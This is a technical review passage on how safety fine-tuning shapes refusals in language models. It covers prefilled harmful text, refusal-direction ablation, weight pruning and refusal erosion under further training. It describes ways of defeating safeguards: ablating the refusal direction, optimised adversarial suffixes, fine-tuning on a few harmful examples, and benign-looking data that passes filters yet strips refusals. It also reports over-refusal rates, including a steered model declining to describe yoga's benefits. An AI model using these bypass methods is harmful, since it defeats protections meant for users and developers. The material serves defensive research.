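A model's failure to stop partway through a harmful answer is underfitting only if the training included such recoveries. If every training refusal started at the first token, a model can learn its objective perfectly and still continue a harmful answer that has already begun.

DPO is a partial exception, because its rejected answers contain harmful text and its loss discourages later harmful tokens as well as early ones. But the loss depends only on each answer's total log-probability. If β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probabilities of the first three tokens by 10 each, the margin reaches 3, and the factor that scales every further update for that pair falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. By then, the later tokens may hardly have changed. The result can depend on how DPO is applied, since Kumar and colleagues report that their easy-to-hard version had effects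 beyond the first few tokens.

An experiment by Lyu and colleagues comes close to separating the two explanations. They trained three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same harmful requests. The first was given only ordinary refusals, the second learned to refuse after 50 tokens of a harmful answer, and the third learned to recover when those 50 tokens interrupted a refusal. For each of the third version's examples, the researchers tried 32 random positions for the harmful text and used the one where the model was most likely to continue it. The table gives ASR for harmful text of two lengths in each place.

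| Training | At the start, 50 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Partway, 50 tokens | Partway, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Recovery at the start | 9.0% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 34.3% |
| Recovery partway | 11.0% | 21.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

Extra training on ordinary refusals left ASR at 80% or more, so the improvement in the other rows came from the recovery examples, not just from more safety data. In the second row, which includes recovery examples, the remaining 9.0% ASR is on new requests with harmful text of the same length and in the same position as in training, so it might reflect underfitting. The higher figures in that row come from changing the length, position or both, so they are failures of coverage.

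The high figures for text inserted partway also show that, even after many tokens of refusal, a short piece of harmful text could turn the refusal into a harmful answer. Training Gemma-2-9B to recover partway through an answer made it more resistant to harmful text in the middle but less resistant to harmful text at the start, where ASR at 50 tokens was 18.1% instead of 13.5%. The position and length of the harmful text are therefore two more dimensions for the coverage grid.

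Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit with much longer text. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained on recovery examples refused 47% to 61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, far more often than the original model. They also report that recovery training increased over-refusal in Llama-2.

Safety training can work even when the KL curve falls early. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, then a reply. The divergence from training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Across five sets of harmful conversations, Llama-3.1-8B's average share of safe replies rose from 66.3% with this format alone to 90.4% after training. Refusals of harmless prompts that look alarming also rose, from 8.0% to 20.4%.

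The reply needed little change because it already followed the decision. When Ma and colleagues forced the untrained model to write "refuse", every reply was safe. But overwriting the decision could also make replies less safe, so a developer using this format should test whether the model recovers from a wrong decision as well as from a harmful opening.

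## What ablation and other internal measurements show

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether its answers change.

### The refusal direction

At each layer of the network, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages of these lists, taken at the same layer and position:

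r = mean(harmful prompts) − mean(harmless prompts)

Suppose a model has only two numbers per token, and the harmful average is (5, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2). Then r is (4, 0), so the two kinds of prompt differ on average only in the first number. Ablating the direction removes the part of the activity that lies along it, which here sets the first number to zero for every prompt. The model then stops refusing, unless it has a way to refuse that doesn't depend on that number. The opposite test adds r to the activity on harmless prompts to see whether the model starts refusing them.

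Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They calculated candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, chose the most effective one using 32 more of each, and tested it on 100 other harmful requests. The models refused nearly all of these requests before the ablation and far fewer afterwards, while most scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

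Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say it is unclear what the direction represents. It might represent danger rather than the decision to refuse, and removing either could stop refusals. Some models could also still avoid harmful answers after ablation if they were given a system prompt. On a second set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for the ablated Llama-2-70B was 62.9% without a system prompt and 4.4% with its default one, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines.

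Later studies found more than one refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, but adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Some components of refusal also remained after ablation. A single direction can therefore control refusals effectively, but it may not be the whole mechanism.

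### How training produces the direction

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety training changes a model's weights. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each prompt combined a task with an object, just as "design a bicycle" and "design a bomb" combine the same task with different objects. This let them control which combinations the safety training covered. They then checked several of the findings on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

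Safety training made small changes to the weights that mainly affected unsafe prompts. The activations of safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters, which were further apart after DPO than after SFT. After training, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variation among unsafe prompts, compared with 12% among safe ones.

The researchers also exaggerated the effect of training by setting the weights to

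W = W_before + α × (W_after − W_before)

where α = 1 gives the trained model and a larger α goes further the same way. For SFT, a value above 1 made the model considerably more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe prompts. Like the result of Bach and colleagues' decoding penalty, this points to underfitting.

A different explanation fits the jailbreaks that succeeded. Their activations were close to those of safe prompts, so the weight changes from safety training barely affected them. One kind exploited a gap in coverage by using task words that were absent from the safety data but meant the same as words in it, much as a request in a language that training left out would. Jain and colleagues examined only successful attacks, however, so their results don't show that similarity to safe prompts could have predicted which attacks would succeed.

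Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looked for the refusal direction at five published checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model: the base model, the versions after SFT, DPO and a first round of reinforcement learning, and the final model. On 60 harmful prompts, the base model seldom refused, and ablation had almost no effect. The other four checkpoints refused nearly every prompt. The SFT checkpoint already had a working refusal direction, which pointed almost the same way as the final model's. But ablating it removed substantially fewer refusals than ablation did at the later checkpoints.

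*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In a version that had received only SFT, ablating the model's own refusal direction lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 99% to 79%. In Meta's fully trained version, ablating that model's own direction lowered the rate from 98% to 1%. Different developers trained the two versions, so they are not successive stages of one run. The base model's refusal direction was very different from both, and ablating it in Meta's version lowered the refusal rate only to 95%. A direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same in all three models. Much of the refusal mechanism therefore seems to come from post-training, and the representation of truth mostly from pretraining.

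### Stable rank and varied refusals

Labunets proposes that refusals depend on so few directions partly because the refusals in training tend to begin with the same word. The argument uses a quantity called stable rank. Put the numbers for each example in one row of a table M. Then

stable rank = (sum of the squares of all entries in M) / (largest sum of squares along any one direction)

The stable rank is 1 when every row lies along the same line, and it rises as the rows spread over more directions.

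Stable rank is simple to calculate for the first tokens of the training refusals. Each row of the matrix represents one refusal, with a 1 for its first token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. With 100 refusals, the squared entries add up to 100, and the largest sum of squares along any one direction is the count of the most common first token, so the stable rank is 100 divided by that count. If all 100 refusals begin with the same token, the stable rank is 100/100 = 1. With four equally common first tokens, it is 100/25 = 4. If one first token occurs 70 times and three others occur 10 times each, it is 100/70 = 1.43, so a few rare alternatives make little difference. "I can't" and "I must decline" count as the same opening because both begin with "I".

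During SFT, an example's gradient at the last layer depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the target token. Refusals that start with the same token therefore push the activations in similar directions, unless the model's predictions vary a lot across those examples.

To test the idea, Labunets taught copies of OLMo-2-1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy's training refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, in balanced numbers. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the activations had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals.

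This change to a dataset is easy to make, but the evidence comes from one small model. For each set of prompts, Labunets calculated the direction and tested the ablation on the same prompts, so the results don't show how well a direction works on new ones. Labunets left attacks on several directions at once for later work, and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence. The experiment also didn't test whether the copies refused disguised requests more reliably.

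A low stable rank can also be a sign of good training. Labunets measured the activations on each harmful prompt relative to the harmless average. In an invented example, all harmful prompts share a shift whose squared length is 9. Individual differences, spread thinly over many directions, add 3 to the average squared length. The stable rank is about (9 + 3)/9 = 1.33. If training doubles the length of the shift, its squared length becomes 36 and the stable rank falls to about 39/36 = 1.08. The model now separates harmful prompts from harmless ones more clearly, but a developer who wanted a high stable rank would think it had got worse.

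### Three training methods on three models

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the training method affects the internal mechanism as well as the behaviour. They trained the base versions of three models with SFT, SFT with written-out reasoning, and ORPO. The first figure in each cell is the ASR on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, and the second is the refusal rate on 250 alarming-looking but harmless requests from XSTest.

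| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

After SFT, Llama refused 59.6% of the harmless requests but still had an ASR of 47.8% on the harmful ones. Compared with the base model, over-refusal had risen by 53.6 points and ASR had fallen by only 7.7. Making this model more or less willing to refuse in general would improve one figure and worsen the other. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned to react to alarming words, which the harmless requests contain and a disguised harmful request can avoid. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

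ORPO gave the lowest ASR in all three models, but some of its advantage could come from its different training data. It used 11,179 prompts, all from the safety dataset, while both SFT methods used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary instructions. ORPO also took fewer steps, about 260 compared with 470, going by the batch size and number of epochs. The two SFT methods are easier to compare with each other because they used the same prompts.

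Adding reasoning had the most consistent effect on the internal mechanism. In every model, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. The study also used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activity on a harmful prompt with the corresponding activity on a harmless prompt. If the model then moves from refusing towards answering, that part of the network contributes to the refusal.

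Patching showed that many components in Gemma contributed about equally to refusals after both SFT and ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues consider this spread desirable because the model doesn't depend on a few fragile parts. But Gemma's ASR on WildJailbreak was 44.2% after SFT and 3.4% after ORPO, so the spread alone can't explain how well the model resisted disguised requests. The researchers also attribute SFT's weakness in both Llama and Gemma to a concentration in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. That explanation fits their patching results for Llama but is hard to reconcile with those for Gemma.

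In Gemma trained with reasoning, adding the refusal direction lowered ASR by 18.8 points at the layers where the direction was strongest, compared with 5.8 points at the layers where patching had the largest effect. The researchers interpret the first group of layers as recognising harm and the second as carrying out the refusal. In Llama, however, adding the direction also destroyed unrelated abilities. After SFT, accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to zero at the higher of two strengths. Any test of this kind therefore needs a check on general ability.

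### Recognising harm, refusing and writing harmful answers

*Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and that some jailbreaks suppressed refusals while the model still represented the request as harmful.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied the difference across 11 harm categories in three models. They used matched prompts, such as one about claiming someone else's tax refund with a stolen ID and another about filing for one's own. For each category, they calculated the average difference in activations, v, and a general harm direction, g, from pairs drawn from all the categories. They then removed the shared part:

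category signal = v − (v · ĝ) ĝ

where ĝ is g scaled to a length of 1. The remaining signal is at right angles to general harm. The researchers added it to the models' activity on up to 100 harmless prompts that each model normally answered. In one test, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. In another, they let the model respond to the request.

The signals for hate and harassment and for adult content had the largest effects on judgments of harm in all three models. The categories ranked in nearly the same order across models by their effect on harm judgments (correlations of 0.89 to 0.97), but less consistently by their effect on refusals (0.59 to 0.80). In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the hate and harassment signal raised the share of prompts judged harmful by 60.6 points but produced a refusal rate of only 1.0%. Adding the illegal activity signal raised harmful judgments by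 just 5.1 points but produced a refusal rate of 7.1%. The two tests added the signals at different tokens, so their results aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, a developer who tracked only the general harm direction could miss categories that the model recognizes as harmful but rarely refuses.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied a third ability, writing the harmful answer itself. They estimated how much each weight helped a model produce harmful answers, excluded weights important for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring remaining weights to zero. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

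The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers under several jailbreaks, including some that had disabled refusals, and they kept most of their general abilities. Removing the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size, didn't have the same effect. Different kinds of harmful answers partly shared a mechanism. Removing the weights identified from malware requests, for example, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

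The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, but they refused more harmless requests than before. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so pruning had disrupted the ability without erasing much of the knowledge behind it. Orgad and colleagues call the pruned weights necessary but not sufficient, because a model with only those weights doesn't work at all.

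They also pruned successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. As training progressed, harmful answers became easier to remove without damaging other abilities. At the SFT checkpoint, this advantage disappeared once the researchers also ablated refusal, so pruning had worked there mostly by making the model refuse. From DPO onwards, pruning reduced harmful answers even without refusals, so post-training had changed more than the model's tendency to refuse. The researchers attribute the change to alignment training but acknowledge that, without a controlled experiment, they can't easily separate its effect from that of more training in general.

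### What fragility under ablation proves

If ablating one direction stops a model from refusing certain prompts, the model depended on that direction to refuse them. A developer can't tell from this result whether the direction carries a general rule or a shortcut, as these invented models show.

| Invented model | Refusals after ablating one direction | Refusals of new phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| One general rule about harm | Few | Most |
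| One shortcut based on alarming words | Few | Few |
| A separate memorised cue for each topic | Most | Few |

The third model would do best under ablation even though it had learned the least general rule. A compact mechanism can be a sign of successful learning, because a rule that covers many kinds of harm has to give them something in common.

The checkpoint results also count against treating fragility as a sign of unfinished training. Ablation removed more refusals from the later OLMo-2-1B checkpoints than from the SFT checkpoint, and more from Meta's version of Llama than from the version with SFT alone. If fragility meant unfinished training, the models with less training would be the more finished ones. It seems more likely that the later training made more of the refusals depend on a common mechanism.

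Ablation is still a security concern when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then alter the model. Someone who can only send prompts has to influence the activations through the text. Arditi and colleagues found one case of this in a small Qwen model, where adding specially optimised text to harmful prompts reduced activity along the refusal direction to roughly the level for harmless prompts. Random text of the same length didn't have this effect. They studied only one such text in one model. Other jailbreaks may work differently, and those that leave the model's recognition of harm intact seem to.

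### What a developer could track during training

A developer with access to the activations could take several of these measurements at every checkpoint.

| Measurement | What it could show | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between average harmful and harmless activations | Whether the model distinguishes the two groups | The groups may differ in topic or wording |
| Similarity of the refusal direction to the previous checkpoint's | Whether training is still changing the direction | A shortcut can be stable too |
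| Fall in refusals after ablation | How much refusals depend on one direction | General rules and shortcuts can both be fragile |
| Stable rank of the activations | How widely the differences are spread | It can fall as the model separates the groups more clearly |

The developer should match the harmful and harmless prompts closely, as Park and colleagues did, and test on different prompts from those used to calculate the directions. Splitting the first measurement by harm category, language and phrasing, as in the coverage grid, would also help. If the distance grows for plain English but not for Swahili, training may not have taught the model to recognise harmful requests in Swahili.

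Internal measurements are probably most useful for diagnosing failures that an ordinary test has already found. Suppose a model complies with 100 harmful requests in a test. For 80 of them, its activity along the harm direction is no higher than for harmless requests, which suggests that the model didn't detect the harm and needs more varied training examples. For the other 20, activity along the harm direction is high but activity along the refusal direction is low. Training the model to refuse when it detects harm may help more with these than adding examples of the same topics. The developer would have to try both remedies to confirm the diagnosis, since a direction may not capture everything the model represents.

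None of these studies establishes that an internal measurement taken during training can predict failures on new prompts. Labunets related stable rank to the effect of ablation, not to such failures. The closest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues' experiments with an artificial language, where the training methods that separated safe and unsafe prompts more clearly also made jailbreaks harder. Those methods differed in other ways too, so the separation may not have been the cause.

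A better test would leave one language or phrasing out of training and record the internal measurements at many checkpoints before testing the model on the omitted prompts. The measurements would be useful if they predicted H on those prompts better than H on ordinary held-out prompts did. The developer would also need to repeat the runs, because small differences can be noise. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma checkpoint twice under matched conditions, the responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from a refusal to an answer.

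## Whether the learned behaviour survives further training

Developers seldom stop training a model after its safety fine-tune. They may go on to DPO for general helpfulness or reinforcement learning on mathematics, and customers may then fine-tune the model for their own tasks. To test persistence, a developer applies the same later training to several checkpoints and measures H before and after. The drop is called refusal erosion:

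erosion = H before − H after

Judging how well a behaviour survives further training requires its rate both before and after that training. A model that ends at 70% may have lost less than one that ends at 60%, or it may have started higher.

The best-known early result comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that training on as few as ten harmful examples could undo a chatbot's safety training. They also found that training on ordinary instruction data could weaken refusals, even when nobody intended it.

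The simplified formula for learning dynamics suggests why ten examples can be enough. Training on an answer to a request pushes the model away from refusing, in proportion to its current chance of refusing that request. If the model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time, training on an answer to it therefore gives nearly the largest push possible, and much of that push should carry over to other harmful requests.

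### Six branches of one model

Two checkpoints can have the same H and still erode differently, as Lu and colleagues showed with a controlled experiment. They took a version of OLMo-2-1B that had read about 49 billion tokens and made six copies. Each copy then read another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text:

- general web text
- web text selected with a different filter
- writing about norms and how AI systems should behave
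- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts
- web pages about mathematics
- synthetic educational text

All six branches then went through the same remaining training, which was SFT on 100,000 examples, some of them refusals, followed by DPO on 60,000 pairs about general helpfulness. The researchers repeated these stages with three random seeds.

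After SFT, the web-text branch refused 89.5% of harmful prompts and the safety-text branch refused 88.2%. The two also differed by only about a point in instruction following and general ability, but they diverged after DPO. The table shows erosion in percentage points on three sets of harmful prompts. For comparison, it includes a seventh copy that skipped the extra text.

| Harmful prompts | No extra text | Web text | Safety text |
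|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (harmful part) | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

By subtraction, the web-text branch ended at 57.3% and the safety-text branch at 64.2%. A developer choosing between them by H after SFT would have picked the one that ended up refusing less. About two-thirds of the difference in average erosion comes from XSTest.

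In the one seed that Lu and colleagues checked, DPO changed the weights of both branches by the same relative amount, about 0.17%, so it didn't simply change the safety-text branch less. A measurement based on the refusal direction didn't clearly distinguish the branches either.

The second kind of web text and the mathematics gave no protection compared with the first kind of web text. The writing about norms gave almost none, although it contained more explicit refusal wording than the safety text, so copying refusal phrases is unlikely to explain the safety text's effect. The educational text has no particular connection with safety, yet after DPO that branch's refusal rate was statistically indistinguishable from the safety-text branch's. With three seeds, a real difference could easily go undetected, but the result makes it less certain that safety content caused the protection.

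The outcome also depended on the order of training, an effect called path dependence. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on 500 million tokens of the safety text and 500 million of the second kind of web text, but in opposite orders. Erosion averaged 20.9 points across the three sets of prompts when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first.

The researchers also replaced DPO with reinforcement learning in the web-text and safety-text branches. Besides the runs on greatest common divisors described earlier, they trained the models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. Both branches solved about 40% of these problems, but the web-text branch lost 18.2 points of refusal and the safety-text branch lost 10.5. Pythia-1B, another small model, showed the same contrast after DPO, with the web-text branch losing 25.3 points and the safety-text branch 10.5.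 With a smaller preference dataset based on human votes, the losses were 9.1 and 6.8 points, respectively.

All these models have about a billion parameters, and the effect shrinks as the earlier training gets longer. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to later versions of OLMo, the safety text's advantage fell from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point advantage varied so much between seeds that it could be zero. If the safety text's share of the total matters, matching the original 1% at 4 trillion tokens would take about 40 billion tokens of safety text.

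The safety-text branch of OLMo also refused more of the harmless borderline requests, although the Pythia version did not. Scores from a harm classifier showed at most a weak difference between the OLMo branches in the harmfulness of their replies. The safety text therefore preserved a tendency to refuse, but there is much less evidence that it prevented harmful answers.

### How much later data, and what it teaches

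A short persistence test can make a model's safety training look more durable than it is. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers and 9,000 harmless ones, then trained it further on between 1,000 and 10,000 ordinary harmless instructions. A judge's average harm score barely changed with the smallest amounts of further training, rose steeply over a middle range and then levelled off. A developer who tested only the smallest amounts would have concluded that the safety training persisted. More examples also meant more optimiser steps, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two raised the harm score.

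Other learned behaviour can also fail late in further training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on code with security flaws to see whether they would start giving malicious replies on unrelated subjects. Only two did so consistently with both random seeds. In the seven runs where the problem appeared, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the problem began. The study didn't measure refusals, but it gives a reason to check them throughout further training and to end that training once the new task is nearly learned.

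The behaviour that later training encourages can matter more than whether the training data are harmful. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions that the model had become more inclined to refuse, each paired with an ordinary helpful answer, which shifted the model from refusing to answering. The share of its replies to AdvBench's harmful requests that contained no refusal phrase rose from 1% to 94%. The average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.01 to 2.82, so many of the new replies were less than fully harmful. Training on ordinary harmless instructions gave a score of only 1.13.

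A content filter flagged none of the 1,000 examples. The model's refusal rate on ordinary harmless requests rose slightly, from 3.0% to 3.5%, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have noticed nothing.

Wang and colleagues trained the model separately on each of the four matched sets described in the section on loss, using the same helpful answers each time.

| Refused before training | Harm score after training |
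|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The direction of the change agrees with the learning-dynamics formula, but the increase isn't proportional to the refusal rate. More than half of it comes between the first two rows. Each row is also a single run. Wang and colleagues also found that a strong initial tendency to refuse wasn't enough to make the model lose its refusals of harmful requests. Those refusals mostly survived if the model could fit the examples by learning to ignore some superficial feature of the prompts.

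This finding complicates the usual repair for over-refusal. Training the model on helpful answers to harmless requests that it wrongly refuses also moves it from restraint to answering. A careful developer would include some refusals of harmful requests to preserve the learned behaviour, whereas the data of Wang and colleagues had none. Even so, H fell by about four points when López-Ávila and colleagues made this kind of repair, so the developer should measure H again afterwards.

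### Starting safer and lasting longer

Safety data that resemble the later training data may produce less durable refusals. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tests this by training Llama-2 base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. The safety examples were the most similar to a later task, the least similar, or a random selection. The researchers measured similarity by comparing a model's internal activity at the end of each example.

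In 15 of 16 comparisons, the models with the least similar safety data gave fewer harmful answers after the later training than those with the most similar data. The later training included two harmless datasets, Alpaca (general instructions) and SAMSum (chat conversations to summarise). After training on Alpaca, the 7B model with 5,000 safety examples gave harmful answers 44.7% of the time when the safety data was similar and 39.7% when it was dissimilar.

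The reported advantage of up to 10.33 points comes from the 13B model after SAMSum, where the rates were 80.33% and 70.00%. But the models with similar safety data were already worse before the later training, averaging 16.67% compared with 10.33%. Subtracting these starting averages from the later rates leaves a difference in erosion of about 4 points. The scores also look like shares of 300 prompts, in which case many of the individual gaps could be chance, and their consistent direction is better evidence than any single gap.

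The same study included models with no safety data at all, which makes it possible to calculate how much of the safety training's effect remained. If R is the rate of harmful answers, then

share retained = (R without safety data, after − R with it, after) / (R without safety data, before − R with it, before)

The table applies this to the 7B model with randomly chosen safety data. "All" means about 7,700 examples.

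| Safety examples | Harmful answers before | After Alpaca | Effect retained | After SAMSum | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | – | 55.7% | – |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% | −2% | 48.7% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% | 25% | 36.7% | 34% |
| All | 3.3% | 32.3% | 38% | 29.7% | 43% |

The models with 1,000 and 5,000 safety examples each lost 34.7 percentage points after training on Alpaca. This was the whole effect of safety training for the first model, but only three quarters of it for the second. The first model's erosion stopped there because none of the effect was left. Simple erosion is therefore a good measure only when the models start at nearly the same rate, as Lu and colleagues' branches did.

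The wording of the training refusals also affects how well the learned behaviour survives. Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on the same requests with three kinds of safe answer: refusals from a fixed list, the usual replies of a chat model, and replies that explained why the request was harmful. They then trained all the models on 10,000 harmless instructions. The last column below gives the share of originally harmless replies that each model lost. This is a rough substitute for the share retained, because the study had no comparable models without safety data.

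| Model | Safe answers in training | Harmful before | Harmful after | Rise, points | Harmless replies lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat model's | 46.5% | 63.8% | 17.3 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Explanatory | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | Chat model's | 18.3% | 73.2% | 54.9 | 67% |
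| Mistral-7B | Explanatory | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | Chat model's | 37.7% | 68.7% | 31.0 | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | Explanatory | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on explanatory answers makes safety last longer. Models trained this way ended with the fewest harmful answers every time, but in Qwen and Mistral this was because they started safer. Safety lasted longer with the chat model's replies than with explanations in Qwen, and about equally long in Mistral. The case against stock refusals is stronger, since they did worst in the last column for all three models. Llama also kept more of its refusals with explanatory answers when the later training was on school mathematics. Its refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2%, compared with 60.6% to 16.2% for stock refusals.

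The proposed reason is that a stock refusal is an "outlier", an answer the original model would have been unlikely to write and that doesn't depend on what the user asked. A model can learn and lose such an answer quickly. *Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) likewise found that a refusal policy fitted too narrowly can be easy to undo. If so, zero loss on a single fixed refusal, as in Wang and colleagues' control run, would be a poor sign that the behaviour will persist. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their answers differed in length and variety as well as in how closely they fitted the request, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

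They also found that the safest model before further training may not be the safest afterwards. For DPO on Alpaca-7B, they compared four ways of choosing the preferred answer from the same pool of safe candidates. Random choice gave the lowest initial rate of harmful answers, 11.9%, while choosing the answers most predictable to the model gave 14.8%. After further training the order reversed, with 61.0% for random choice and 58.6% for the most predictable answers. That gap is small, but choosing the least predictable answers gave a clearly worse 65.8%.

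### Harmful training that came before the safety fine-tune

Path dependence can also work against the developer. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) made two copies of each of three Qwen1.5 models. They gave one copy ordinary safety training, and trained the other on 1,000 harmful answers before giving it the same safety training. Afterwards, both copies gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.5% of test requests. The researchers then trained both on harmful answers again, using the same examples in the same order, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) during this training. The ASR figures are averages over three runs.

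| Model size | Earlier harmful training | ASR at the start | After 200 examples | After 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | No | 0.2% | 18.5% | 26.7% |
| 0.5B | Yes | 0.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| 4B | No | 0.2% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| 4B | Yes | 0.0% | 44.8% | 41.0% |
| 7B | No | 0.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| 7B | Yes | 0.0% | 47.3% | 51.5% |

The 4B model that had previously been harmful lost its refusals faster than the one that had not, but the gap had disappeared by 800 examples, so measuring only at the end would have missed it. At 7B, the gap after 200 examples was about 4 points, but runs varied by 7 or 8 points, so that result is weak.

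Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to traces of the earlier training. When they measured the models' internals before the final stage, they found slightly more words for harmful goals and methods in the models whose earlier training was harmful. At 4B, these models had an average of about 0.1 more such words per list of 20 candidates.

A narrower explanation is possible, because every stage used the same 1,000 prompts. The copies previously trained on harmful answers had already seen the exact answers used in the final stage and may have relearned them faster. Recall alone cannot explain the result, since the test requests came from a different set, but quickly relearning familiar answers could have helped the behaviour spread. Using new harmful examples in the final stage would show whether the earlier training had left the models more vulnerable in general.

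### Unfinished learning or ordinary overwriting

A fall in H after later training doesn't establish that the safety fine-tune was unfinished, because later training can change the weights that store any fine-tuned behaviour. In the six-branch study, the safety text lost most of its protective effect when web text followed it, even though the model had finished training on the safety text.

A control behaviour would help separate the two explanations. A developer could teach the same model to decline questions about chess until it declined 95% of new ones. The chess examples would match the harmful-request examples in number and in variety of wording. The later training would contain neither chess nor harmful requests. Ordinary instruction data reward answering, so they should tend to weaken both kinds of refusal. Instruction following would be a poor control because the later data usually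 reinforce it. The table shows three invented outcomes.

| Harmful requests refused | Chess questions declined | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% → 60% | 95% → 60% | Later training weakens any refusal taught this way |
| 95% → 60% | 95% → 90% | The safety refusals have a particular weakness |
| 95% → 90% | 95% → 60% | Earlier training also supports the safety refusals |

The second outcome would suggest a problem in the safety data or in what the model had learned before. It could also arise because harmful requests cover far more subjects than chess does. A stricter version would therefore have the model decline questions on many harmless subjects.

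Zhang and colleagues nearly ran a control of this kind when they trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed sentence unrelated to refusing. The model learned this sentence about as fast as a fixed refusal, almost perfectly within roughly 100 steps. They used the comparison to study learning, but applying the same later training to both models would show whether the unrelated sentence disappears as fast as the refusal.

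Schreiber and Goldstein used a different control, which varies the later training instead of the behaviour. For each model trained on insecure code, they trained a matching model on secure code and counted only the difference between the two. Applied to refusals, this would separate the erosion caused by harmful examples from what any fine-tune of the same length would cause. They also found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, but those models also had more alignment to lose. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the pattern may reflect general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

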